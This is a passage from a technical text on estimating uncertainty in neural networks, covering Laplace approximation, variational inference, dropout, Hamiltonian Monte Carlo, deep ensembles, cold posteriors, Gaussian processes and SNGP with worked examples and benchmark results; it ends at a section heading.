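The difficult part of Bayes' rule is p(D), an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Trying 10 values for one weight takes 10 evaluations of the likelihood, but trying every combination of 10 values per weight in a network with 1,000 weights takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The posterior of a neural network also has no simple shape. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every prediction unchanged, so a layer with 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings that fit the data equally well.

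The Laplace approximation takes a network trained in the usual way and fits a normal distribution centered on its weights. The curvature of the log posterior at its peak determines the distribution's width. In the one-weight model, the log posterior is −½w² − 2(1 − w)² plus a constant. It peaks at w = 0.8 with a second derivative of −5, so the variance is 1/5. The approximation is exact here because the posterior is normal.

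For a network, the usual version also replaces the output with a linear approximation around the trained weights. The variance of the output is then $JH^{-1}J^\top$, where J holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights and H is the curvature matrix. J has the same role as x in the one-weight model. With a million weights, H has 10¹² entries, so users often keep only its diagonal or treat only the last layer as uncertain. The method takes little computation and works on an already trained network, but it describes only one peak of the posterior.

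Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. The user chooses a simple family of distributions q(w) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over draws from q. This appears to require p(D), but a short derivation avoids it:

1. By Bayes' rule, log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D).
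2. Substituting this into the divergence gives

$$\text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] + \log p(D)$$

3. The last term does not depend on q, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid w)] - \text{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term of this objective rewards fitting the data and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The divergence cannot be negative, so the objective is never larger than log p(D), and researchers call it the evidence lower bound.

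The most common family, called mean-field, gives each weight an independent normal distribution. This distorts the result when the data make the weights dependent on each other. In the model with an intercept, observations at x = 1 determine the sum of the slope and intercept but provide little information about either one alone. The best mean-field approximation gives the slope and intercept a variance of 0.2 each.

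| Input | Exact variance of the prediction | Mean-field variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x = 0 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| x = 1 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| x = 10 | 47 | 20 |

The approximation overestimates uncertainty where the data lie and underestimates it elsewhere. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) describes work by Odgers and colleagues that found overestimation in real networks as well.

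Monte Carlo dropout is simpler. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. Users normally switch it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the network many times on each input and averaging the results. They interpreted this as a form of variational inference. The method needs only one trained network, but the spread of the results depends on the dropout rate, so the user has to tune it. In the one-weight model with a rate of 0.1 and plenty of data, w would be about 1 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest. The variance at x = 1 would stay near 0.09 even after 4,000 observations, when the exact posterior variance is about 0.00025.

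Markov chain methods draw settings from the posterior by taking many small random steps. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to each step of gradient descent, so the weights wander around the posterior instead of settling at its peak. With step size h and standard normal noise ε, the update for the one-weight model is

$$w \leftarrow w - h(5w-4) + \sqrt{2h}\,\varepsilon$$

In the long run, w has the correct mean of 0.8. Its variance is 0.205 for h = 0.01 and 0.267 for h = 0.1, so larger steps save time but add error. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the weights momentum, then accepts or rejects each move to correct such errors. It converges to the exact posterior if it runs long enough, but every step uses the whole training set. Faster versions use small batches of data and usually omit the correction, which leaves some bias.

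A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. With the one-weight model, every member would end up at 0.8, so the ensemble would show no uncertainty, although the posterior variance is 0.2. Members of a neural network ensemble do disagree, because they end up at different peaks. Some newer methods also push the members apart during training. Cheng and colleagues describe versions that push apart the predictions instead of the weights, since very different weights can produce the same predictions.

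The table compares typical costs. The figures for dropout, variational inference and ensembles follow Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*

| Method | Training | Storage | Network runs per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laplace | One network, then the curvature | One network plus the curvature | One plus derivatives, or one per sample |
| Mean-field variational inference | One network with a mean and a spread per weight | Two networks' worth | One per sample |
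| Monte Carlo dropout | One network | One network | One per sample |
| Markov chains | One or more long chains | One network per sample kept | One per sample |
| Deep ensemble of five | Five networks | Five networks | Five |

### Calibration on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such methods on shifted data. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. They also included temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one constant chosen on held-out data. The table gives the expected calibration error over all the corrupted test sets.

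| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

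Ensembles performed best under severe corruption, and five members gave most of the benefit. Size alone did not explain their advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals. Dropout improved calibration on ImageNet, but its predictions were slightly worse overall than the single network's (the median squared error of the probabilities was 0.754 against 0.733).

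Variational inference did best on shifted versions of the MNIST digits but was difficult to get to work on ImageNet, so results from small problems are a poor guide to larger ones. Every method, including ensembles, became less calibrated as the shift grew.

### Sharpened posteriors and near-exact sampling

None of these results shows how the exact posterior would perform. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, argued that it would perform badly. They drew samples from altered posteriors of the form

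$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}$$

where T is a temperature, unrelated to temperature scaling. T = 1 is the standard posterior, and a lower T gives a sharper, or "cold", one. In the one-weight model, T = 0.1 keeps the mean at 0.8 but cuts the variance from 0.2 to 0.02, as if each observation had occurred ten times and the prior had a tenth of its variance.

With a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the standard posterior made worse predictions than a single ordinary network. Accuracy improved once the temperature T fell below 0.1, and even T = 0.0001 gave higher accuracy than either the standard posterior or the single network. On IMDB film reviews, the best temperatures were roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Two diagnostic tests suggested that the sampler was accurate, so Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the problem lay in the prior or the likelihood. If they were right, better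 approximations of the posterior would not help.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, checked this with HMC on the full training set. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips and about 70,000 gradient steps for each sample. Sampling for CIFAR-10 took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. The "distance" column below shows how far each method's class probabilities on clean images are from those of HMC, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences and averaged over images. For HMC, it compares one chain with the other two.

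| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Distance from HMC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% | 0.074 |
| Cheaper sampler with momentum and cycles | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.099 |
| Langevin dynamics on small batches | 89.3% | 78.8% | 0.110 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 0.190 |

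On clean images, the standard posterior did very well. On film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures tested. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code from Wenzel's team and traced the benefit of cold posteriors to data augmentation, the routine practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image, because the benefit disappeared without it. The comparison in the table also omits augmentation, which normally makes a single network much more accurate, so the results do not show that HMC would beat a network trained in the usual way.

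The distances also bear on whether deep ensembles are Bayesian. Ovadia and colleagues class them as non-Bayesian, as do Choi and colleagues. Izmailov and colleagues object that ensembles approximated the averaged prediction better than mean-field variational inference, which is generally considered Bayesian, and about as well as Langevin dynamics. This result seems a good reason to judge a method by its predictions instead of its origin. But they observed the agreement in certain networks, and the one-weight model shows that it can fail completely.

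Researchers have also proposed other explanations of cold posteriors. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) argue that common priors imply far more random label error than carefully checked datasets such as CIFAR-10 contain, so a sharper posterior may better reflect what people believe about the labels. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that the cold posterior effect arises only if the standard posterior underfits the data.

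Cheng and colleagues tested several approximations with four families of priors on three image collections, lowering T from 1 to 10⁻⁷. Mean-field variational inference improved markedly at low temperatures even without augmentation, so augmentation cannot be the whole explanation. The mean-field example above suggests that a lower temperature also helps by reducing excess uncertainty near the data. The Laplace approximation gave mixed results, and the family of priors made little difference. Cheng and colleagues advise users to choose the approximation and tune its temperature on held-out data before spending much effort on priors. This is sensible, but the resulting probabilities then depend on the held-out data resembling the data in use, much as conformal prediction does.

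### Why averaging can fail on shifted inputs

HMC was no more accurate than a single network on corrupted images, which is surprising because people often recommend Bayesian methods for shifted data. It classified 44% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 69% for a MAP network. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that one cause is weights that the training data do not determine.

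In MNIST, the corner pixels are always zero. The weights attached to them have no effect on any training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise makes those pixels nonzero in a test image, each sampled network multiplies them by weights drawn from the prior and passes the result to the next layer. MAP training and ordinary ensembles avoid this because weight decay pushes unused weights to zero.

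A linear model would handle this well. Suppose the one-weight model has a second input that was always zero in training, so the training data didn't determine its weight. If that input is 3 in a new case, the weight adds 9 to the variance but leaves the average prediction unchanged. In a network with nonlinear layers, the random weights also change the average prediction and can make it wrong.

The same problem arises whenever some combination of inputs is constant in training. If every training slide has a black border, a new scanner that leaves a grey border could trigger it. In tests on MNIST, a Bayesian convolutional network with one choice of prior fell to chance accuracy on foggy or brightened digits, while an ensemble remained above 90%. Cold posteriors did not help much on average. Izmailov and Nicholson's team improved the results with a prior that gives little variance to directions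 in which the training images do not vary, but this requires recognising those directions in advance.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) questions the near-exact HMC samples. The accuracy of different chains differed by up to 8% on some corruptions, so the chains had probably not fully converged. But that difference is too small to explain a gap of 25 points on pixelated images, and the dead-pixel argument does not depend on those chains.

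### Priors and surplus weights

Modern networks have many more weights than they need, and critics have argued that this makes their posteriors too fragmented to sample and their priors meaningless. Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, reach a more favourable conclusion. Their simplest example is a linear network with M hidden units:

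$$y = \Big(\sum_{m=1}^{M} u_m v_m\Big)\,x$$

The data determine only the sum of the products $u_m v_m$. If the sum must equal 1 and M = 100, the average product is 0.01, so each weight considered alone looks almost like a draw from the prior. The network has still learned from the data, because together the weights produce the right sum. Kobialka and colleagues call this pattern "prior conformity" and also found it in the middle layers of deeper networks.

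Extra weights can also make sampling easier. In a small network, separate peaks in the posterior can trap a Markov chain. Extra weights open paths between the peaks and make it rarer for a chain to get stuck in some other ways. For example, in a ReLU network with a positive input, a chain can get stuck if all M hidden units output zero. If the weights are distributed symmetrically around zero, the probability that all the units output zero is 2⁻ᴹ, which is 25% for two units and about 0.1% for ten.

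The experiments used up to 10 million samples from 10,000 chains. Prediction quality levelled off after about 10 to 20 chains, so a useful approximation does not require sampling from every peak of the posterior. Most of the theory covers fully connected ReLU networks, and part of it applies only close to the best-fitting solutions with the smallest weights.

These findings are compatible with the failures on corrupted images. Some surplus weights can vary without changing the predictions for any input, as when a change in one hidden unit offsets a change in another, so letting the prior determine them is harmless. Varying the weights on dead pixels leaves the predictions unchanged only for the training images, so the choice of prior matters when corruption alters those pixels.

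### Cost and accuracy at scale

Wenzel and colleagues wrote in early 2020 that nobody had publicised an industrial deployment of a Bayesian neural network. Recent work has made these networks faster to run. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, passed a mean and a variance through each layer, so that one run of the network replaced many randomly sampled ones. On embedded processors, this was several orders of magnitude faster than a simple implementation of variational inference. An even faster method used one shared network with an ensemble of final layers trained to give different predictions.

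Such savings may reduce reliability under shift. When Ovadia and colleagues applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer, the median calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was about 0.136, slightly worse than for a plain network. Klein's final layers have the advantage of being trained to disagree, but they still share all their features. If the shared part turns bladder tissue into features typical of prostate cancer, every final layer receives those same misleading features.

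In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still treat full deep ensembles as the gold standard and associate the strongest uncertainty estimates with methods that explore several peaks of the posterior. Evidence on very large networks is limited. The largest model Cheng and colleagues compared was an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, and researchers working on language models mostly apply Bayesian methods to small added components. A hospital choosing a method for a large image classifier therefore has stronger evidence for a small ensemble than for any closer approximation of the posterior.

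### When Bayesian probabilities are right on average

Bayesian predictions are guaranteed to be calibrated on average if the true model is drawn from the prior, the likelihood is correct and the calculation is exact. In the earlier example with three cancer patients, the prior gave models A and B equal probability. Suppose there are many hospitals, half following A and half following B. Among those whose first three patients all had cancer, 98.5% follow A. The next patient has cancer in 79% of all the hospitals in this group, which matches the predicted probability.

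The coverage of a Bayesian credible interval is an average over possible true weights as well as data sets. In the one-weight model, the central 90% posterior interval contains the true weight 90% of the time when averaged over the prior. But it contains the true weight in 93% of data sets if that weight is 0, and in only 63% if it is 3. The conformal guarantee holds for any distribution of exchangeable data, so it does not depend on the true weight.

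The obvious objection to the prior is that nobody believes millions of weights follow independent normal distributions. One reply is that the prior matters less as data accumulate. With 400 observations instead of four, the interval contains the true weight about 90% of the time in both cases. A second reply is that the prior matters only through the functions it makes probable, which depend largely on the network's architecture. For infinitely wide networks, these functions follow a Gaussian process. Izmailov and Vikram's team measured accuracies of 86.3% to 86.9% on film reviews with three different priors. Both replies are convincing for inputs like the training data, but they fail for dead pixels, because no amount of data from the same source will determine the weights on those pixels.

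More data cannot correct a wrong likelihood. If the true weight is 0 and the noise variance is 4, but the model assumes a variance of 1, the 90% interval contains the true weight 64% of the time with four observations and 59% with 400. The posterior also becomes too narrow if a laboratory trains on ten patches from each patient but treats them as independent. The usual remedy is to estimate the noise from the data or adjust the temperature. Adlam and colleagues showed that for Gaussian process regression, changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the prior, so the result is still a valid posterior. For classification, there is no exact equivalence, and the adjustment is a practical correction.

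The Bayesian guarantee assumes an exact calculation, which is never achieved for a large network. A less exact method may still serve the user better, since ensembles and Langevin dynamics were more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. However, the guarantee does not explain those results, which come from the properties of the approximations themselves. Users have to check calibration on labelled data, and a check on familiar tissue does not test the predictions for bladder tissue.

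## Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions f such that the values of f at any finite list of inputs have a joint normal distribution. It lets us put a prior directly on a model's predictions. A Bayesian neural network has a prior over its weights instead, and what that prior implies about the predictions is hard to work out.

Two functions specify it. The mean function gives the expected value of f at each input, and users normally set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel:

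$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The length scale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs are nearly unrelated. With ℓ = 1, the correlation is 0.88 at distance 0.5, 0.61 at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3.

### The posterior, worked by hand

Suppose the data are n inputs with outputs y, each equal to f plus independent normal noise of variance σ². The posterior for f at a new input $x_*$ is then exactly normal, with the mean and variance that D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, write as

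$$m(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\,k_*$$

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and $k_*$ is the list of kernel values between the new input and each training input. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of K. The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The variance is the prior variance, $k(x_*,x_*)$, minus the reduction due to the training data.

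For a single observation, y = 1 at x = 0, with ℓ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, K is k(0, 0) = 1, so the matrix to invert is K + σ²I = 1.1. At distance 0.5, $k_*$ is $e^{-0.125}$ = 0.882. The mean is 0.882/1.1 = 0.80 and the variance is 1 − 0.882²/1.1 = 0.29.

| Distance from the observation | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
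| 2 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

By distance 3, the prediction has returned to the prior. In contrast, the one-weight model in the previous section had no uncertainty in its prediction at x = 0, even without data there.

As in that model, the observed outputs do not affect the variance if the kernel settings are fixed. If the observation had been 50 instead of 1, the mean at distance 0.5 would be 40 and the variance would still be 0.29.

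### What a wrong kernel does

The variance is therefore only as good as the kernel. The next table repeats the example with other length scales.

| Length scale | Mean and variance at distance 0.5 | Mean and variance at distance 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.29 | 0.01 and 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.76 and 0.37 |

A length scale that is too short wastes data because the model treats even close neighbours as unrelated. One that is too long is more dangerous because the model can greatly understate its uncertainty. If the true length scale is 1 and the user assumes 5, the expected squared error at distance 3 is about 1.56, more than four times the predicted variance.

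Users usually choose the settings that maximize the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs under the prior. Suppose two observations are a distance of 1 apart. Outputs of 1 and −1 are about 300 times as probable with ℓ = 1 as with ℓ = 5, while outputs of 1 and 1 are twice as probable with ℓ = 5 as with ℓ = 1. Fitting the kernel to the outputs therefore makes the variance depend on them, but only through a few settings that apply to the whole input space.

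The kernel also determines which inputs count as close. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data from a periodic function and found a mean squared test error of 0.014 with a periodic kernel and 0.029 with the squared exponential. Under a periodic kernel with period 3, an input at distance 3 from x = 0 is equivalent to x = 0, so the variance there would be 0.09 instead of 1. This lower variance is correct only if the function repeats with that period, and is otherwise badly overconfident.

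### Reducing the cubic cost

Inverting an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, so doubling the data makes the calculation eight times as long. With a million training examples, K has 10¹² entries and takes up 8 terabytes. Two standard approximations avoid building K.

The first summarises the data by the function's values at m representative inputs, called inducing points. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) states that this keeps many properties of the exact process but has difficulty with high-dimensional inputs. One reason is that the points must cover the region where the data lie. A grid with ten points per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and 10 billion in ten.

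The second replaces the kernel with random features. Draw a weight vector w from a standard normal distribution and an offset b uniformly between 0 and 2π, and compute cos(w·x + b). Do this D times and scale the results:

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(Wx+b)$$

Here each row of W is one draw of w, and the vector b holds the D offsets. The inner product φ(x)·φ(x′) is close to the squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, because 2 cos(w·x + b) cos(w·x′ + b) averages to cos(w·(x − x′)) over the offsets, and averaging that over normal w gives exactly $e^{-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/2}$. The Gaussian process becomes a Bayesian linear model like the one-weight model, but with D weights. With 1,024 features, the typical error in the kernel between distant inputs is about 0.03.

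| Method | Operations | For a million examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | n³ | 10¹⁸ |
| 500 inducing points | nm² | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 1,024 random features | nD² | 10¹² |

Inducing-point and random-feature approximations can both distort the variance. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) tested both in one dimension. Far from the data, the inducing-point version's predictions depended on where the inducing points were. The random-feature version returned to the prior, as the exact process does, apart from small ripples caused by its cosine features.

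### Distance between images

Even with faster computation, the squared exponential kernel is unsuitable for raw images because it measures similarity by pixel distance. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which can be scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Adding barely visible noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number moves the image a squared distance of about 15. If a 20 × 20 pixel patch changes from normal tissue to cancer, and each of its 1,200 numbers changes by 0.1, the squared distance is only 12. For any length scale, the kernel therefore gives the image with the new cancer a higher similarity to the original than it gives the noisy copy.

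One remedy, called deep kernel learning, is to apply the kernel to a neural network's features, h(x), instead of to the pixels. These features can ignore noise and respond to cancer, but training favors features that discard anything that does not help predict the training labels. If the network is trained only on prostate tissue, it may discard information about which organ an image shows. If it then maps bladder tissue to the same features as a prostate cancer in the training set, the kernel between the two images is 1, and the Gaussian process assigns the same uncertainty to both.

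Deep kernel learning can suffer from feature collapse, in which the network maps inputs far from the training data onto the features of training examples. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed that the training objective encourages this unless the network is constrained, and they proposed limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses the same kind of constraint in a model that predicts many outputs at once.

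### Infinitely wide networks

A neural network also has a kernel of its own, even if nobody adds one. Consider a network with one hidden layer of H units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\sum_{j=1}^{H} v_j\,\text{ReLU}(u_j\cdot x)$$

Suppose the prior makes all the weights independent and normal, with variance 1 for the entries of $u_j$ and 2 for $v_j$. The H terms are then independent and have the same distribution, so by the central limit theorem their scaled sum approaches a normal distribution as H grows. The outputs for any list of inputs also become jointly normal in this limit, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning credit this result to Radford Neal in 1996, and its extension to deeper networks to two papers from 2018. In those networks, each layer's kernel is calculated from the previous layer's.

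For the network above, the kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{\pi}\,\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert x'\rVert\,\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big)$$

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The distance between them does not appear. The prior variance k(x, x) is ‖x‖², so an image twice as bright has four times the prior variance. Two inputs in the same direction have a correlation of 1 however far apart they are.

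Suppose the only observation is an image of length 1, with noise variance 0.1. For the same image at r times the brightness, the posterior variance is r² − r²/1.1, or about 0.09r². It is 9.1 at r = 10 and 0.02 at r = 0.5. It is zero for a completely black image (r = 0), even though the training data contain no such image. Adding biases changes these numbers, but the prior variance still grows with the length of the input.

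An independent normal prior on every weight implies a definite belief about functions, one that few people would choose deliberately. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) explain in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that with a squared exponential kernel, the prior variance is the same everywhere and training points reduce it only nearby, so the variance is low roughly where the data are dense. They found no similar reason to expect this with the ReLU kernel. The choice of activation matters because infinitely many cosine units give a kernel close to the squared exponential, a fact that random features also exploit.

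Real networks have finite width, but on two-dimensional toy data, D'Angelo and Henning drew weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found that networks of moderate width had uncertainty patterns like those of the infinite limit. It is less certain that large image classifiers resemble the limit, because the kernel of the infinite network is fixed before training, whereas much of the success of real networks comes from learning features from the data.

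### The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. SNGP modifies a single ordinary network to combine learned features with a kernel that depends on distance.

A worst-case argument supports predicting equal probabilities for inputs far from the training data, where the data don't constrain the true label. With three labels, probabilities of 1/3 each give a logarithmic loss of 1.10 whichever label is correct. Any other prediction gives at least one label a probability below 1/3, and the loss is larger if that label is correct. To predict this way, a model needs to measure how far an input is from its training data. The approach is cautious, since unfamiliar inputs often resemble known classes.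 For example, uniform predictions would have discarded the lung model's correct answers on squamous cancers from other organs.

The first modification limits how much layers can shrink or stretch distances. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. Suppose the corrections for any two inputs are at most α times as far apart as the inputs themselves, with α below 1. The block's outputs are then between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs, because the correction can add or remove at most a fraction α of the original distance. With α = 0.5, three blocks keep distances between 0.125 and about 3.4 times their original size.

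To enforce the limit, the method estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix during training, the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. If the norm is 3 and the limit is 0.9, the method multiplies the matrix by 0.3. ReLU activations never increase distances, so the whole correction then stays within the limit.

The theoretical protection is weak for deep networks. With α = 0.5 and ten blocks, it guarantees only that the distance between two inputs' features is between 0.001 and 58 times the original distance. The guarantee also applies only if the features have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true. Liu and colleagues argue that strict preservation would be undesirable anyway, since it pushes the network towards copying its input. Features that preserved pixel distance exactly would also inherit its faults. The method needs a limit loose enough for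 the network to learn what matters in an image but tight enough to prevent collapse, so users tune it on held-out data.

The second modification replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The network passes its features h(x) through 1,024 random cosines with fixed weights to produce φ(x), and the score for each class is a weighted sum φ(x)·β. Ordinary training fits β along with the earlier layers.

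Class labels do not have normal noise, so the exact posterior formulas no longer apply. SNGP uses the Laplace approximation for β instead. In the two-class case, it adds up one matrix over the training data during the final pass and inverts it once:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top, \qquad v(x) = \phi(x)^\top\,\Sigma\,\phi(x)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example i. (The labels affect this variance slightly, through $p_i$.) A new image needs one run of the network and about a million extra multiplications for v(x). The method then shrinks the scores before applying softmax:

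$$p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{scores}}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right)$$

In the bladder example, the scores (0, 0, 4.2) gave a confidence of 0.97 in cancer. A variance of 1 reduces this only to 0.95, while a variance of 25 reduces it to 0.64. The confidence therefore depends on the kernel's amplitude, a constant that multiplies k and sets the largest possible variance. The 2022 version of the method estimates the amplitude on held-out data. When an image's features are far from all the training features, the variance is large and the scores move towards zero, which gives each label a probability of about 1/3. Neither effect occurs if the network maps the bladder tissue to the features of a prostate cancer.

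SNGP treats only the last layer as uncertain. Unlike ensembles and Bayesian neural networks, it does not capture uncertainty about the network's other weights (*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness*, 2021).

### Tests from 2020 to 2022

In the first tests, on CIFAR-10, SNGP took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for an ordinary network and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten. The 2022 paper tested each modification separately. The table gives the expected calibration error on corrupted photographs and on chatbot requests, some of which were outside the 150 services the chatbot offered.

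| Model | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet, corrupted | Chatbot requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.153 | 0.103 | 0.024 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.150 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.099 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.092 | 0.047 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.042 | 0.050 | 0.009 |

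SNGP came close to the ensemble with a fraction of the computation. The Gaussian process layer accounted for nearly all of the improvement on the photographs, and only the chatbot test needed both parts. In the 2020 paper, the layer alone had an error of 0.175 on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 0.090 for the full method, which made spectral normalization look essential. The later version tuned the amplitude, which may explain why the results changed. Whatever the reason, the case for spectral normalization on images is weaker than the original results suggested.

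### Tests in 2026

SNGP did not match a deep ensemble in a benchmark of more than 20 methods by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, although Gillis and Trappenberg's survey still describes it as doing so. Each model could decline its least certain answers, and its score was its accuracy averaged over all rates of declining. On ImageNet, SNGP scored 0.892, the unmodified network 0.927 and a deep ensemble 0.935. SNGP was also slightly worse than the unmodified network at detecting unfamiliar images. The ImageNet models started from weights trained without spectral normalization, which may have put SNGP at a disadvantage. But SNGP also scored below the unmodified network on CIFAR-10, where training started from scratch.

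Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the real inputs of 13 data sets but generated the outputs from known priors, so they could calculate how uncertain a model should be at each input. Of 17 methods, an SNGP variant and another Gaussian process model ranked inputs most accurately by epistemic uncertainty. The SNGP variant's rank correlation with the true values was 0.65, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning without the distance constraint.

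They also added spectral normalization to other networks. It raised the correlation by about 0.10 for four methods that read uncertainty from a single network's features, while strong weight decay raised it by at most half as much. Ensembles and dropout did not benefit, since their uncertainty comes from disagreement between models. These were regression problems on numerical tabular data, where distance between inputs is more meaningful than it is between images, which may be why SNGP did so much better here than in the ImageNet benchmark.

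The test closest to the tissue classifier is in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026). On images of white blood cells, SNGP was 98.1% accurate and the ordinary network 98.4%, with calibration errors of 0.003 and 0.004. SNGP took 11% longer per image than the ordinary network, while dropout with ten runs took more than seven times as long. SNGP separated blood cells from other tissues almost perfectly, but a second model, trained on brain plaques, failed to separate those plaques from plaques in another collection. A later section describes a cancer subtyping system that combines SNGP with conformal prediction.

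In *Flexible Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Process for Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, El-Bachir, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) applied a variant to simulations of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The model predicts whether a particle will stay on a stable path in the accelerator, which otherwise requires a slow simulation. They trained it on 1,065,273 simulated particles, far too many for an exact Gaussian process, and an ensemble would also have needed more computing power than they had. Their version learns the prior variances during training by maximising the marginal likelihood, so users have fewer settings to tune by hand.

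It was 96.8% accurate with a calibration error of 0.019. A method that fits a normal distribution to each class's features reached 97.0% and 0.016, and dropout reached 96.1% and 0.020. El-Bachir and colleagues trained each model only once, so these small differences do not show which method is better. They set the limit on each weight matrix at 1.1, a value at which the distance theorem no longer rules out collapse.

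## Epistemic uncertainty and how it is measured

A Gaussian process gives a variance at each input. For a classifier, whose prediction is a list of probabilities, researchers usually measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. A prediction that assigns all its probability to one label has an entropy of zero, and an even split between two labels has an entropy of 0.69 nats, or one bit.

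### The entropy decomposition

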